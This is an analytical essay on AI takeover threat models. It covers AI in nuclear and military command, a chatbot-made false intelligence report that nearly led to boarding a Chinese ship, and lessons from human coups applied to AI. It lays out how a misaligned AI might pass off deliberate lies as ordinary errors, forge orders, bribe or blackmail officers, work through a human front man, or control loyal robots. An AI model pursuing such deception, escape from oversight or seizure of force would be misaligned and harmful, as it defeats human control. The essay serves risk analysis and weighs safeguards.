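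The US defence act for 2025 made it official policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it mentions the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". That principle covers the launch order more clearly than the advice a president receives beforehand. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to speed up its use of AI throughout the armed forces, so the use of AI near nuclear decisions could grow without breaking the rule about launches.

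AI Frontiers argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, will keep AI out of nuclear decisions because they don't want to share such power. This is a good reason to expect that no leader will give an AI the authority to launch. But a ruler who refuses to share power may still rely on advice from an AI that seems to have no ambitions of its own.

FAS held its first roundtable on these questions in February 2025, with 30 participants from government, universities and think tanks. They broadly agreed that the danger depends on the task. AI that predicts when equipment needs maintenance poses little risk, because people can check its results without time pressure. AI that helps with war plans, targeting or decisions is much riskier, because there is little real data to test it on and people may not have time to check its results.

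The participants knew of no official American guidance or measurements for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command. There was also no agreed meaning of "human control". According to most official statements, a president who has a few minutes to approve an AI's recommendation is in control, even if nobody present can explain the recommendation. FAS therefore recommended turning human control into specific technical requirements and training, and barring AI from the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority. It also wanted officials to check first whether simpler changes could give leaders more time.

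The second roundtable, in February 2026, had more than 60 participants. Drawing on it, FAS warned of "function creep", in which AI that the armed forces adopted for maintenance or monitoring gradually comes to be used in making decisions. It recommends a new review, new tests and new permission for each such move. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who wrote a paper for the participants, would also extend the programme that vets Americans who work with nuclear weapons. He points to cases in which people's behaviour changed after they interacted with AI systems, and the programme will need to cover such changes as AI spreads into nuclear command.

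## Military command software and the false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that, according to an intelligence report, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from a chatbot. Nobody had broken into a military network, and there is no sign that the chatbot did anything except answer a question badly. But the false report nearly led to the use of armed people and aircraft that no intruder could have operated.

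### How far the operation went

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their sources were four people familiar with the incident.

The error began when an analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The intelligence had originated with Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

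The reformatting may have done as much harm as the original mistake, because an official format makes an answer look as if trained analysts wrote and checked it. An officer who saw the same answer in a chat window would know where it came from and might well doubt it.

Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and others confirmed that aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials went back to the original data and found that it didn't support the report. They then learned about the chatbot, and the military called off the boarding. The check seems to have depended on somebody deciding to look again. Intelligence experts quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* said the government has no single standard for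 verifying what its AI tools produce.

The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this, and neither it nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, didn't immediately respond either. Dozens of articles have repeated the story, but most rely on the same four anonymous sources.

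Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons want an official investigation. They asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access. The senators cited public reports and offered no new evidence. Their letter says Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the false report, but CNN reported that the material the analyst fed to the chatbot came from that command. An inspector general could determine what the command did and identify the chatbot. CNN couldn't identify it or establish what the ship was really carrying.

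One source said the report "almost started a war", but this is hard to judge. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched the ship by agreement in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. But an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, particularly if a Chinese warship had been nearby.

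### What a false report can and cannot direct

An AI that uses a false report doesn't have to find crews for captured weapons. The existing crews trust their commanders, the commanders trust the report, and everyone does the job they trained for. In terms of the four conditions, the AI needed access only to one analyst, the report provided command, and the armed forces supplied operation and endurance because they believed they were acting for their own government.

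But a false report can only get commanders to do what they would have done if it were true. American forces were ready to intercept nuclear components on their way through a war zone, but a cargo manifest wouldn't have led them to shell Washington. A misaligned AI that wanted to use an army this way would have to invent threats that the army already had plans for, and those plans might not involve attacking the AI's own enemies.

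The false report also gave no control over what happened next. If the Americans had boarded the ship, they would presumably have found the mistake when they opened the cargo. A missile strike allows no inspection, so an AI could do more with false reports about missile targets than about ships to be boarded.

An AI would need many false reports to steer a whole war, and each could expose the others. If investigators had a 30% chance of tracing any one report to a faulty or dishonest AI, they would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of tracing at least one of five. Commanders might then stop using the tool. The AI's best protection would be that ordinary chatbots also make things up, so investigators who caught a deliberate lie might mistake it for an ordinary error, correct it and keep the tool.

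People also tend to check AI less as they get used to it. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which users spent less and less time examining a language model's answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Intelligence analysts are better trained than most chatbot users to doubt their sources, but in a war they have less time to check them.

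### Maven Smart System and GenAI.mil

The most important AI system in American command is probably Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It now combines satellite images, radar tracks and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff choose a weapon for each. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, said in May 2025 that Maven had more than 20,000 users. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that an Army headquarters using Maven could handle targeting with about 20 people, compared with some 2,000 for the same work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

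GenAI.mil is much closer to an office chatbot. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025, at first with Google's Gemini, for unclassified work such as drafting documents and summarising reports. It had more than a million users by February 2026. The analyst's chatbot could draw on secret intercepts, so it was probably a different tool, unless the analyst pasted the intercepts into GenAI.mil.

The Pentagon is adding similar models to its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, lists companies with agreements to deploy AI on those networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. The Pentagon says it wants the models to combine data and help soldiers make decisions.

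People still make the main decisions, although software prepares more and more of what they base them on:

| Step | What software can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reading intelligence | Sort, combine and summarise it | Whether to believe the result |
| Finding targets | Mark objects and suggest targets | Whether to accept each target |
| Planning | Suggest a weapon or unit | Which plan to use |
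| Ordering an attack | Pass on the order | Whether to attack |
| Carrying it out | Guide some weapons in flight | Whether to load, launch or board |

In the ship case, AI did most of the first step, and the people responsible for the later steps relied on its output. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that summarises a manifest, because a chatbot isn't a weapon.

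The other incident in the senators' letter shows that human approval does not always prevent mistakes. During the same war, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that about 175 to 180 people died. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used AI tools to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike. But the military's database still listed the school building as a military site.

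It is unclear whether AI contributed to this mistake. Former military officials and others familiar with the bombing said that people were responsible, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

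A shortage of targeting staff matters more when software speeds up everything else. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, software produced hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. If checking each target took ten minutes, checking 1,000 would take 167 hours, so seven teams would have to work around the clock to finish in a day. Staff can check many targets before a war starts. But if they check a target against the same outdated database it came from, they will approve it no matter how long they take.

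### China and Israel

China's use of AI in command is harder to document. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an openly available model from Meta into a chatbot called ChatBIT, meant to handle intelligence and answer questions about operations. Chinese military procurement notices from 2025 also mention models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. These records cover what the army is studying and buying, but not which headquarters use the models or what an officer has to check before acting on their advice.

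In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli forces in Gaza had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. An intelligence officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officer's account is right, a person approved each target but had too little time to find most of the errors.

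An AI that supplied such a list would greatly influence whom an army attacked. But it couldn't make the army knowingly attack its own side, and humans would still control the pilots, bombs and fuel.

### Khursheed and Turner on buying what an AI would have to seize

Khursheed and Turner go much further in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026). They argue that ordinary military procurement could give an AI the equipment it would otherwise have to seize, and that the public might not see the warning signs because these may stay classified.

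When armed forces buy command software, they remove most of the obstacles an AI would face in taking over their systems. They give the software an account on their network, so it doesn't have to break in as a hacker would. They also train people to follow its output, hire technicians to keep it running and defend it against intruders. If the software controls weapons that need no crew, it could meet all four conditions, with the government it might turn against paying for it. Officials would hand over control gradually, through contracts that each looked reasonable.

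The point about secrecy also has some support. The public knows about the attack on Hugging Face mainly because a private company disclosed it within days, and outside investigators then published what they found. If agents misbehaved in the same way on a classified network, most AI researchers would never see the records. The ship story came out only after several months, and only because people talked to journalists without permission.

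Classification hides a problem from the public more reliably than from the army. Officers have a strong interest in knowing whether their weapons will obey them, probably stronger than OpenAI's interest in a cheating test agent. Inspectors general and some members of Congress also have clearances, though the senators had to ask for their inspectors to be let in. But a secret programme has fewer people who can recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure, and those who run it may be reluctant to report a fault that could end it.

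The largest gap in the argument is between the software armies have now and the killer robots in the title. Maven and GenAI.mil give people information and suggestions, and most attack drones still need somebody to prepare and launch them. A misaligned model in today's command software could mislead a headquarters, perhaps disastrously, but it couldn't keep fighting once officers stopped following its advice. Armies would have to keep buying more autonomous weapons for years before an AI could control decisive force.

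### Fast software and slow armies

Steckler doubts this will happen soon, because armed forces change slowly. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a study of barriers to AI adoption in August 2026, and armies have many such barriers. Maven took eight years to grow from a drone video project to a system with 20,000 users, despite having money and support from senior officers throughout.

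GenAI.mil had a million users in about two months. It needed no new aircraft, bases or crews because people could open it as a web page on computers they already had. Steckler's claim therefore holds up well for tanks and ships but badly for office software, which produced the false report about the Chinese ship. An army can change how it chooses targets very quickly without replacing any of its weapons.

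The Pentagon also wants to adopt AI faster. When Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced its AI strategy in January 2026, he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The accompanying memo called for giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models, at all levels of classification. Promises to remove barriers are hard to keep, and past defence secretaries have made similar ones about procurement. But some of these barriers are also safeguards, because a slow approval process gives people time to ask how a chatbot's answers will be checked.

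Leaders can also start using AI without waiting for a procurement office to approve it. Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, have asked the White House about reports that President Trump spent hours talking to the chatbot Grok in December 2025. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* says he reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. The White House has until 11 November to brief them. Even if the reports are accurate, nobody knows whether Grok's answers affected the decision to capture him.

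Removing a system may take longer than adopting it. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI. Trump declared that the whole government would stop using Anthropic's tools. Within hours, American forces used them in an attack on Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

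The use of the tools within hours of the president's order shows that such an order doesn't remove an AI system from an operation already under way. It doesn't prove that the armed forces couldn't do without the tools, since no large organisation replaces its software that quickly. A commander who began to suspect during a war that a system was misaligned would face the same choice between using it a little longer and fighting without it.

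The dispute is also some evidence against the gloomier view. The government was willing to give up a leading model, and it had other suppliers to turn to. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions deals with SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. As long as several companies can do the work, an army doesn't depend on any one of them in the way Cotra fears. But the government changed suppliers because one had refused to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons, so the change removed that restriction as well as bringing in competition.

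To judge whether Steckler or Khursheed and Turner are closer to being right, it would help to know how often officers reject the software's suggestions and whether a headquarters can still do its job with the software switched off. If 20 people now do the work of 2,000, the other 1,980 may no longer be available or may have forgotten how to do it. Exercises without AI would show whether the headquarters can still manage, just as blackout drills show whether utilities that have stopped operating substations by hand can still do so.

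### Whether smaller wars push states into taking risks

War could shorten the delays that Steckler expects. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether smaller wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker country, make catastrophes involving AI more likely. They question whether these wars matter much less than wars between great powers, the focus of most research on AI and war.

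They consider three ways in which smaller wars could increase the danger of losing control of AI:

- Governments under pressure may deploy systems that they have not made safe. This depends on how much speed or ability safety would cost them, and armies also value weapons that behave predictably.
- A state that a long war has worn down may use AI to replace missing officials, intelligence staff or commanders. A misaligned system would then have more information and authority. If the AI assisted people instead of replacing them, the effect could be much smaller, or even reversed.
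- In the confusion of a war, people may find it harder to notice that an AI is out of control, work out which system is responsible and stop it. On the other hand, AI could also help them monitor what is going on.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work. They give no probabilities for it because they think any figures would be falsely precise. All three mechanisms require smaller states or armed groups to get very capable AI, and they don't predict when that might happen. They are more confident that smaller wars make great-power war and catastrophic terrorism more likely, though they mostly judge the direction of the effect, not its size.

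The false report about the Chinese ship fits their concern about great-power war much better than their concern about loss of control. While the United States was fighting a weaker country, a hurried report nearly led it into a confrontation with a nuclear-armed rival. The case gives less support to the idea that war causes hasty deployment, since Hegseth announced his strategy before the war with Iran began. Rivalry with China and a belief in the technology were apparently enough to cause hasty deployment without a war.

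A misaligned AI that controlled one small, exhausted state would still be far from having decisive force. Smaller wars could matter more for what larger armies learn from them. If a desperate government let an AI choose and attack targets without human approval, and then won, generals elsewhere would have a much stronger case for buying the same system, even if nobody knew whether it was safe.

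## Soldiers and officials: what coups show about obtaining obedience

In a coup, a few people take over a state by turning some of its forces against the government. The soldiers, weapons and fuel already exist, and most people in uniform keep doing their jobs. A coup is therefore the closest human precedent for an AI that wants to commandeer an army. But coup plotters are usually officers or officials whom the soldiers already know, and an AI would have to give soldiers some other reason to obey.

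### A small part of the state against the rest

Edward Luttwak (2016), in *Coup d'État*, defines a coup as the infiltration of a "small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to take control of the rest from the government. They need a few units to seize the main buildings and officials in the capital, but they don't have to defeat the rest of the army. All the other units only have to stay out of it until the new government is giving the orders, and keeping a unit in its barracks for a day is much easier than getting it to fight.

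Luttwak calls a coup a kind of politics that needs guns "as an aid to persuasion". Coups rarely succeed if the plotters do much shooting, and they fail if the shooting turns into a civil war. In 1972, four Moroccan fighter jets attacked the king's airliner, reportedly on the orders of the defence minister, Mohammad Oufkir. The airliner landed safely, loyal troops protected the king, and Oufkir was dead by the end of the day. An AI that hijacked four jets would have the same firepower as Oufkir and even less support on the ground.

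Rulers who fear coups keep several armed forces, so that none has a monopoly on force, and they spy on all of them. South Korea gave up this protection in 1977, when it merged three military security organisations to coordinate better against the North. Two years later the president was assassinated, and Chun Doo-hwan, the two-star general who ran the merged organisation, used it to seize power. Armies that put all their forces under one AI command system to improve coordination could create a similar weakness. But divided forces fight foreign enemies less well, and Luttwak blames such divisions for several Arab defeats.

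Seizing a government can also be easier than keeping it. Luttwak thinks plotters could carry out a coup in Britain but would not stay in power for long, because officials and the public would act to restore a legitimate government.

### Officers who want to be on the winning side

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) explains how the political scientist Naunihal Singh disagrees with Luttwak about why coups succeed. Luttwak stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill, as one would for a battle. Singh interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana, and most told him that they chose the side they expected to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

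Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and has to guess what that will be. Suppose two officers, A and B, each command a regiment in the capital. Both slightly prefer the present government, but above all they want to avoid fighting each other. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
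|---|---|---|
| A joins the coup | 2, 2 | −10, −10 |
| A stays loyal | −10, −10 | 3, 3 |

If A thinks B will join with probability q, joining is worth 2q − 10(1 − q) to A, and staying loyal is worth −10q + 3(1 − q). A should join if

q > 13 ÷ 25

or 52%. Two officers who would both rather keep the government may therefore overthrow it, if each thinks the other is slightly more likely than not to join.

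The coup plotters' most important task is to bluff officers into believing that most of the army has already joined, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. A broadcast should announce that the coup has won rather than explain why it is justified. Senior generals succeed more often than junior officers because they have the connections to make the claim believable.

Orbach accepts much of this but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, so they leave out coups in which loyalty to one person was decisive. During the plot against Hitler in July 1944, some German officers believed the conspirators' claim that the army had joined them. Support collapsed after the radio reported that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebel officers held much of the city centre, and undecided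 colleagues were starting to favour them until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the rebellion.

In the table, this kind of loyalty would raise the value each officer places on keeping the government. If that value were 10 instead of 3, the required probability would rise from 52% to about 63%, so loyal officers would be harder to bluff but could still be bluffed.

### Moscow, August 1991

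On the morning of 19 August 1991, Soviet television showed *Swan Lake* between announcements that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee had taken over. The committee consisted of Vice President Gennady Yanayev and seven others (The Moscow Times, *On This Day in 1991 a Coup Was Attempted in Moscow*, 2019). Gorbachev was in fact at his residence in Crimea. He had been due to sign a treaty the next day that would have moved power from Moscow to the Soviet republics, according to the National Security Archive (2011).

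The plotters had far more formal authority than most, since they included the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB. *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (Foye, 1991) traces the orders they gave. At 4:30 that morning Yazov reportedly signed a coded directive that put troops on alert, cancelled leave and ordered them to cooperate with the KGB and the interior ministry. His generals were surprised but at first carried out his orders. The commander of the Moscow military district announced a curfew on television, and the commander in the Volga-Urals region reportedly urged tougher action against Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic.

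Obedience broke down when officers were ordered to act against Yeltsin, who was resisting from the Russian parliament building. On the evening of 19 August a deputy defence minister told Pavel Grachev, the head of the airborne forces, to arrest Yeltsin. According to The Moscow Times (2011), Grachev said that he and all his deputies refused. He then called the commander of Alpha, the KGB's elite special unit, who also agreed not to act.

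Grachev had good reason to describe himself as a resister once Yeltsin had won. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) reports his later testimony that he had attended two planning sessions for the coup. When he sent a battalion to the parliament, he let the plotters believe it had taken control of the building and told Yeltsin it had come to protect him. Singh would expect an officer to behave this way when he doesn't yet know who will win.

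The committee controlled state television and banned several independent broadcasters, but it did not control what people believed, and two radio stations kept transmitting from the parliament building. In The Moscow Times (2018), a journalist from a critical television news programme recalls that he and his colleagues didn't try to go to work because they were certain that troops had already seized their studio. That belief was enough to keep them off the air for the time being, whether or not any troops were there.

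Singh argues that Yeltsin's side had much less force than the committee but convinced the army and the public that troops were deserting the committee in great numbers. The committee became almost certain that its soldiers would disobey and cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment. On the morning of 21 August the high command ordered the troops out of Moscow.

Others put more weight on the officers' reluctance to shoot. Sebestyen (2026), in *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*, writes that the plot was bound to fail once the army refused to fire on protesters. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) adds that the officers expected to take the blame for any bloodshed, because the plotters would not put their orders in writing and politicians had left officers to take the blame before.

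The two explanations are compatible. Suppose joining meant firing on a crowd, so that even a successful coup was worth −8 to each officer in the table. Each would then join only if he thought the other was at least 87% likely to join. Yeltsin therefore only had to make officers modestly doubt that the coup would succeed.

The 1991 coup attempt in Moscow also suggests that forged orders would have limits, even if an AI could imitate a defence minister perfectly. The real defence minister was one of the plotters, and units obeyed routine orders such as cancelling leave and moving troops, but not orders that an officer might go to prison for carrying out, such as arresting Yeltsin.

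### Turkey in 2016

Plotters in the Turkish armed forces followed Singh's advice in July 2016. They occupied a major television station and broadcast that they had taken over. But they had failed to capture or kill President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the country by video call on another channel. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, all the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and it had collapsed by the next day.

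Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer monopolise information and that Singh underrates civilians. Luttwak had already written in the 2016 edition of his book that seizing "the radio station" achieves little, because countries now have many broadcasters and people get much of their news from social media. An AI might interfere with more of these channels at once than soldiers could, but it would still have trouble hiding a president who was free to appear in person, or crowds that officers could see for themselves.

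### How often coups succeed

About half of coup attempts succeed. A widely used dataset by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne lists 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a very low standard compared with a takeover that humans could never reverse.

An AI's chance of success could differ from that of coup plotters, who succeed about half the time. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that this rate mostly reflects when plotters choose to act. They wait until the odds justify the risk of execution, so if governments became harder to overthrow, fewer people would try, but those who did would still succeed about half the time. An AI facing replacement might try at much worse odds.

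Capozza also says the plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rates. This fits Singh's view that influence over other officers matters more than strength. An AI would find that influence hardest to acquire.

### Forged orders, money and threats

An AI could help a coup most by changing what officers believe about one another. It could imitate voices, send different messages to thousands of people at once and keep track of who has replied. Telephone orders are especially easy to fake, and the Soviet plotters preferred them because such orders left no paper trail.

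People sometimes obey a convincing fake. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals had faked his colleagues. But transferring money was part of his job, as boarding suspicious ships was for the American forces who nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake. A fake is less effective when the real person can respond. In March 2022, hackers published a crude fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, and he quickly released a genuine video denying it. People might believe a better fake for longer, particularly if the AI had also cut off communication with the person it was imitating, but officers would then have reason to wonder why they couldn't reach that person.

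Confusion might still help, because if officers can't tell which orders are real, many will probably stay in their barracks until they know more. In Luttwak's account, plotters need only this inaction from most of the army. But they also need a few units to act, and those units would be getting the same contradictory messages.

Bribes and blackmail could win over individual officers. Luttwak points out that corruption encourages coups because whoever seizes a corrupt state can become very rich. But a bribed officer has to trust an AI he has never met to pay him the rest of the money after he commits treason, and a blackmailed officer has a strong reason to want the AI destroyed.

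Each approach to an officer also risks discovery. If every officer has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Human plotters reduce this risk by starting with friends. An AI that officers already used for advice might learn who was discontented without asking, which would be a much safer way to begin. The agents that invented people to pressure a software maintainer in 2026 lacked this advantage and failed, even though they only wanted a code change.

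An AI would also lack the personal standing that helps coup leaders obtain obedience. In April 1961 four French generals took over Algiers with a parachute regiment. *The Planning of the Coup d'État*, a chapter of Luttwak's book, explains that their prestige and rank let them quickly control the local command. President de Gaulle then appeared on television in uniform and forbade soldiers to obey them. Many conscripts heard him on their own radios, and the revolt collapsed within days. The generals' standing was not enough against someone with more standing and a legal right to command.

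### What the persuasion experiments measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI persuades people. It covers four experiments in which 6,923 people had a total of 18,978 conversations. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and AISI, first published the results in June.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. A person or an AI then tried to increase that agreement in a text chat, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the participant rated the statement again. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the topics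 and got paid time to research them.

| Who did the persuading | Increase in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The debaters' coaching included practice against the AI and a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Of the people who initially disagreed with a statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

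The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the accuracy of the claims made little difference.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. After the chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

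Most of the effect wore off. In a follow-up to the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### From a donation to an order to fire

Getting a soldier to fire on his government's defenders is much harder than persuading the study's participants, who risked at most a pound. An officer who joins a failed coup may lose his life. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to higher stakes, spoken conversation or people who would refuse to take part. They also note that the persuaders were strangers to their audience and might do worse against someone the audience already trusted. An officer would also hear from his commander,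 his friends and possibly his family.

The AI's advantage came from long written replies full of facts, which are also less useful in a coup. They work on someone who has agreed to sit and read them, but Grachev had to decide during a tense evening of orders and telephone calls. An AI that had to speak at human speed might persuade him about as well as a good debater, but the experiments give no reason to expect more.

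An AI that persuaded one officer would still need his subordinates to obey. His order has to pass through deputies and junior officers to soldiers who can see whom they are aiming at, and any of them can refuse, delay or phone someone. The AI could talk to all of them separately, which no human plotter could do, but they also talk to one another and would soon notice if each had heard a different story.

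The effect fades, but this matters much less here because the Moscow coup lasted three days and the Turkish one less than a day. An AI would need lasting loyalty only afterwards, to stay in power. Under Singh's theory, the AI's task would also be easier than the comparison with donations suggests, because it would have to convince officers only that their colleagues had joined, not that its cause was right. Nobody has tested how well AI can do this with soldiers. A claim about what the next regiment is doing may be easier to believe than a political argument, but an officer can also check it with one call.

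### A human front man

An AI could get around its lack of standing by working through somebody who has it. Such a person might betray the AI, as Steckler pointed out, but he would be easier to manage if he thought the AI was working for him. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, briefly raises the possibility that people might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and that the coup could succeed for a while until the systems seized power themselves.

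A general who already wanted to overthrow his government would be the obvious partner for an AI planning a coup. He would have rank and friends in other units, and he could announce the coup on air. The AI would work out which officers were likely to join and how to persuade each of them. The soldiers would be following a person they knew. Investigators who uncovered the plot might arrest the general and leave the AI running, because it would look like his tool.

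After a successful coup, however, the soldiers would obey the general, and the AI would still control only what he chose to hand over. If he became suspicious and ordered his staff to switch it off, it would need a second coup to stop him, and it could no longer rely on his rank. The AI would be much safer if he had meanwhile replaced his soldiers with machines, which a new dictator might well want to do for his own protection.

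### Machines that do not have to consent

*AI-Enabled Coups* focuses mainly on the danger of replacing soldiers with machines. Even dictators depend on people who can refuse to obey, and established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A robot that always follows one person's orders removes this obstacle. It would obey regardless of which side seemed likely to win, and broadcasts like those by Yeltsin and de Gaulle would have no effect on it.

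The report describes four ways in which somebody could use such machines:

- The armed forces buy robots that obey the head of state or a commander even when the orders are illegal.
- A developer secretly makes its AI loyal to one person. That AI then builds the same loyalty into later systems, including those the armed forces buy.
- Somebody with much better hacking tools than everyone else takes over the robots, disabling some and using the rest.
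- A company or an official uses AI to design and build a private army before anyone can stop it.

The first three ways require armed forces to already use autonomous machines widely, and all four require AI far more capable than today's. Steckler's evidence of slow adoption by armies therefore counts against an early coup of this kind. But the machines would not have to replace the whole army. According to the report, a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the army didn't intervene. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, so a coup might need only a few thousand robots in the capital rather than millions across the country.

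That comparison assumes that the other units would stand aside for machines as they have for generals. Officers have often stayed out of coups because they could live under either government and wanted to avoid a civil war. They would probably be much less willing to accept a government run openly by an AI. In the table's terms, the value of staying loyal would be far higher than 3. A president using robots could claim to be acting lawfully, and many officers might hesitate long enough for him to win. More of them would probably fight an AI that had no human to speak for it.

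*AI-Enabled Coups* also considers a coup without robots, in which plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers use. The adviser tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Within a few minutes, this would make the whole army more confident of the coup's success. A misaligned adviser could do the same without being hacked. The deception would work best on officers who had stopped telephoning one another because the adviser was faster.

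The plotters in the report are people, mostly heads of state, military officials and executives of AI companies. They want AI that obeys them reliably, so a system with goals of its own would endanger them too. A misaligned AI wouldn't need anyone to make the robots loyal to a leader. If copies of it already ran the robots, it could stop obeying.

Some safeguards therefore work much better against people than against misaligned AI. The report recommends requiring several officials to approve orders to military AI, which would stop a rogue general but not a system that ignores orders. It also wants developers to share powerful AI widely so that no executive has a monopoly, but if the shared model is misaligned, more institutions will be using it. Buying military AI from several companies helps against both dangers, unless the companies' models have the same flaw. Audits that look for hidden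 goals also help against both, since an auditor doesn't need to know in advance whether a goal came from an executive or an accident of training.

Armed forces could also keep enough human soldiers near the capital to defeat the machines stationed there. A president or an AI that wanted to seize power would then need those soldiers to join in or stand aside, as coup plotters do now.

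## Factories: occupied industry and Taiwan's chip plants

Germany seized some of Europe's best factories in the Second World War and produced a great deal in them. But it had soldiers and police there, and a 1930s gun factory was much easier to run than the chip plants that a misaligned AI would want today.

### Czech arms works

Germany occupied Bohemia and Moravia, the western part of Czechoslovakia, in March 1939. The Czech army did not fight, so the Germans got the factories undamaged, with the workers still in them. The most valuable was the Škoda Works, the world's second-largest maker of artillery after Germany's Krupp. According to Wiśniewski, Škoda could make 103 guns a month in 1938, and the whole Czechoslovak arms industry employed about 60,000 people.

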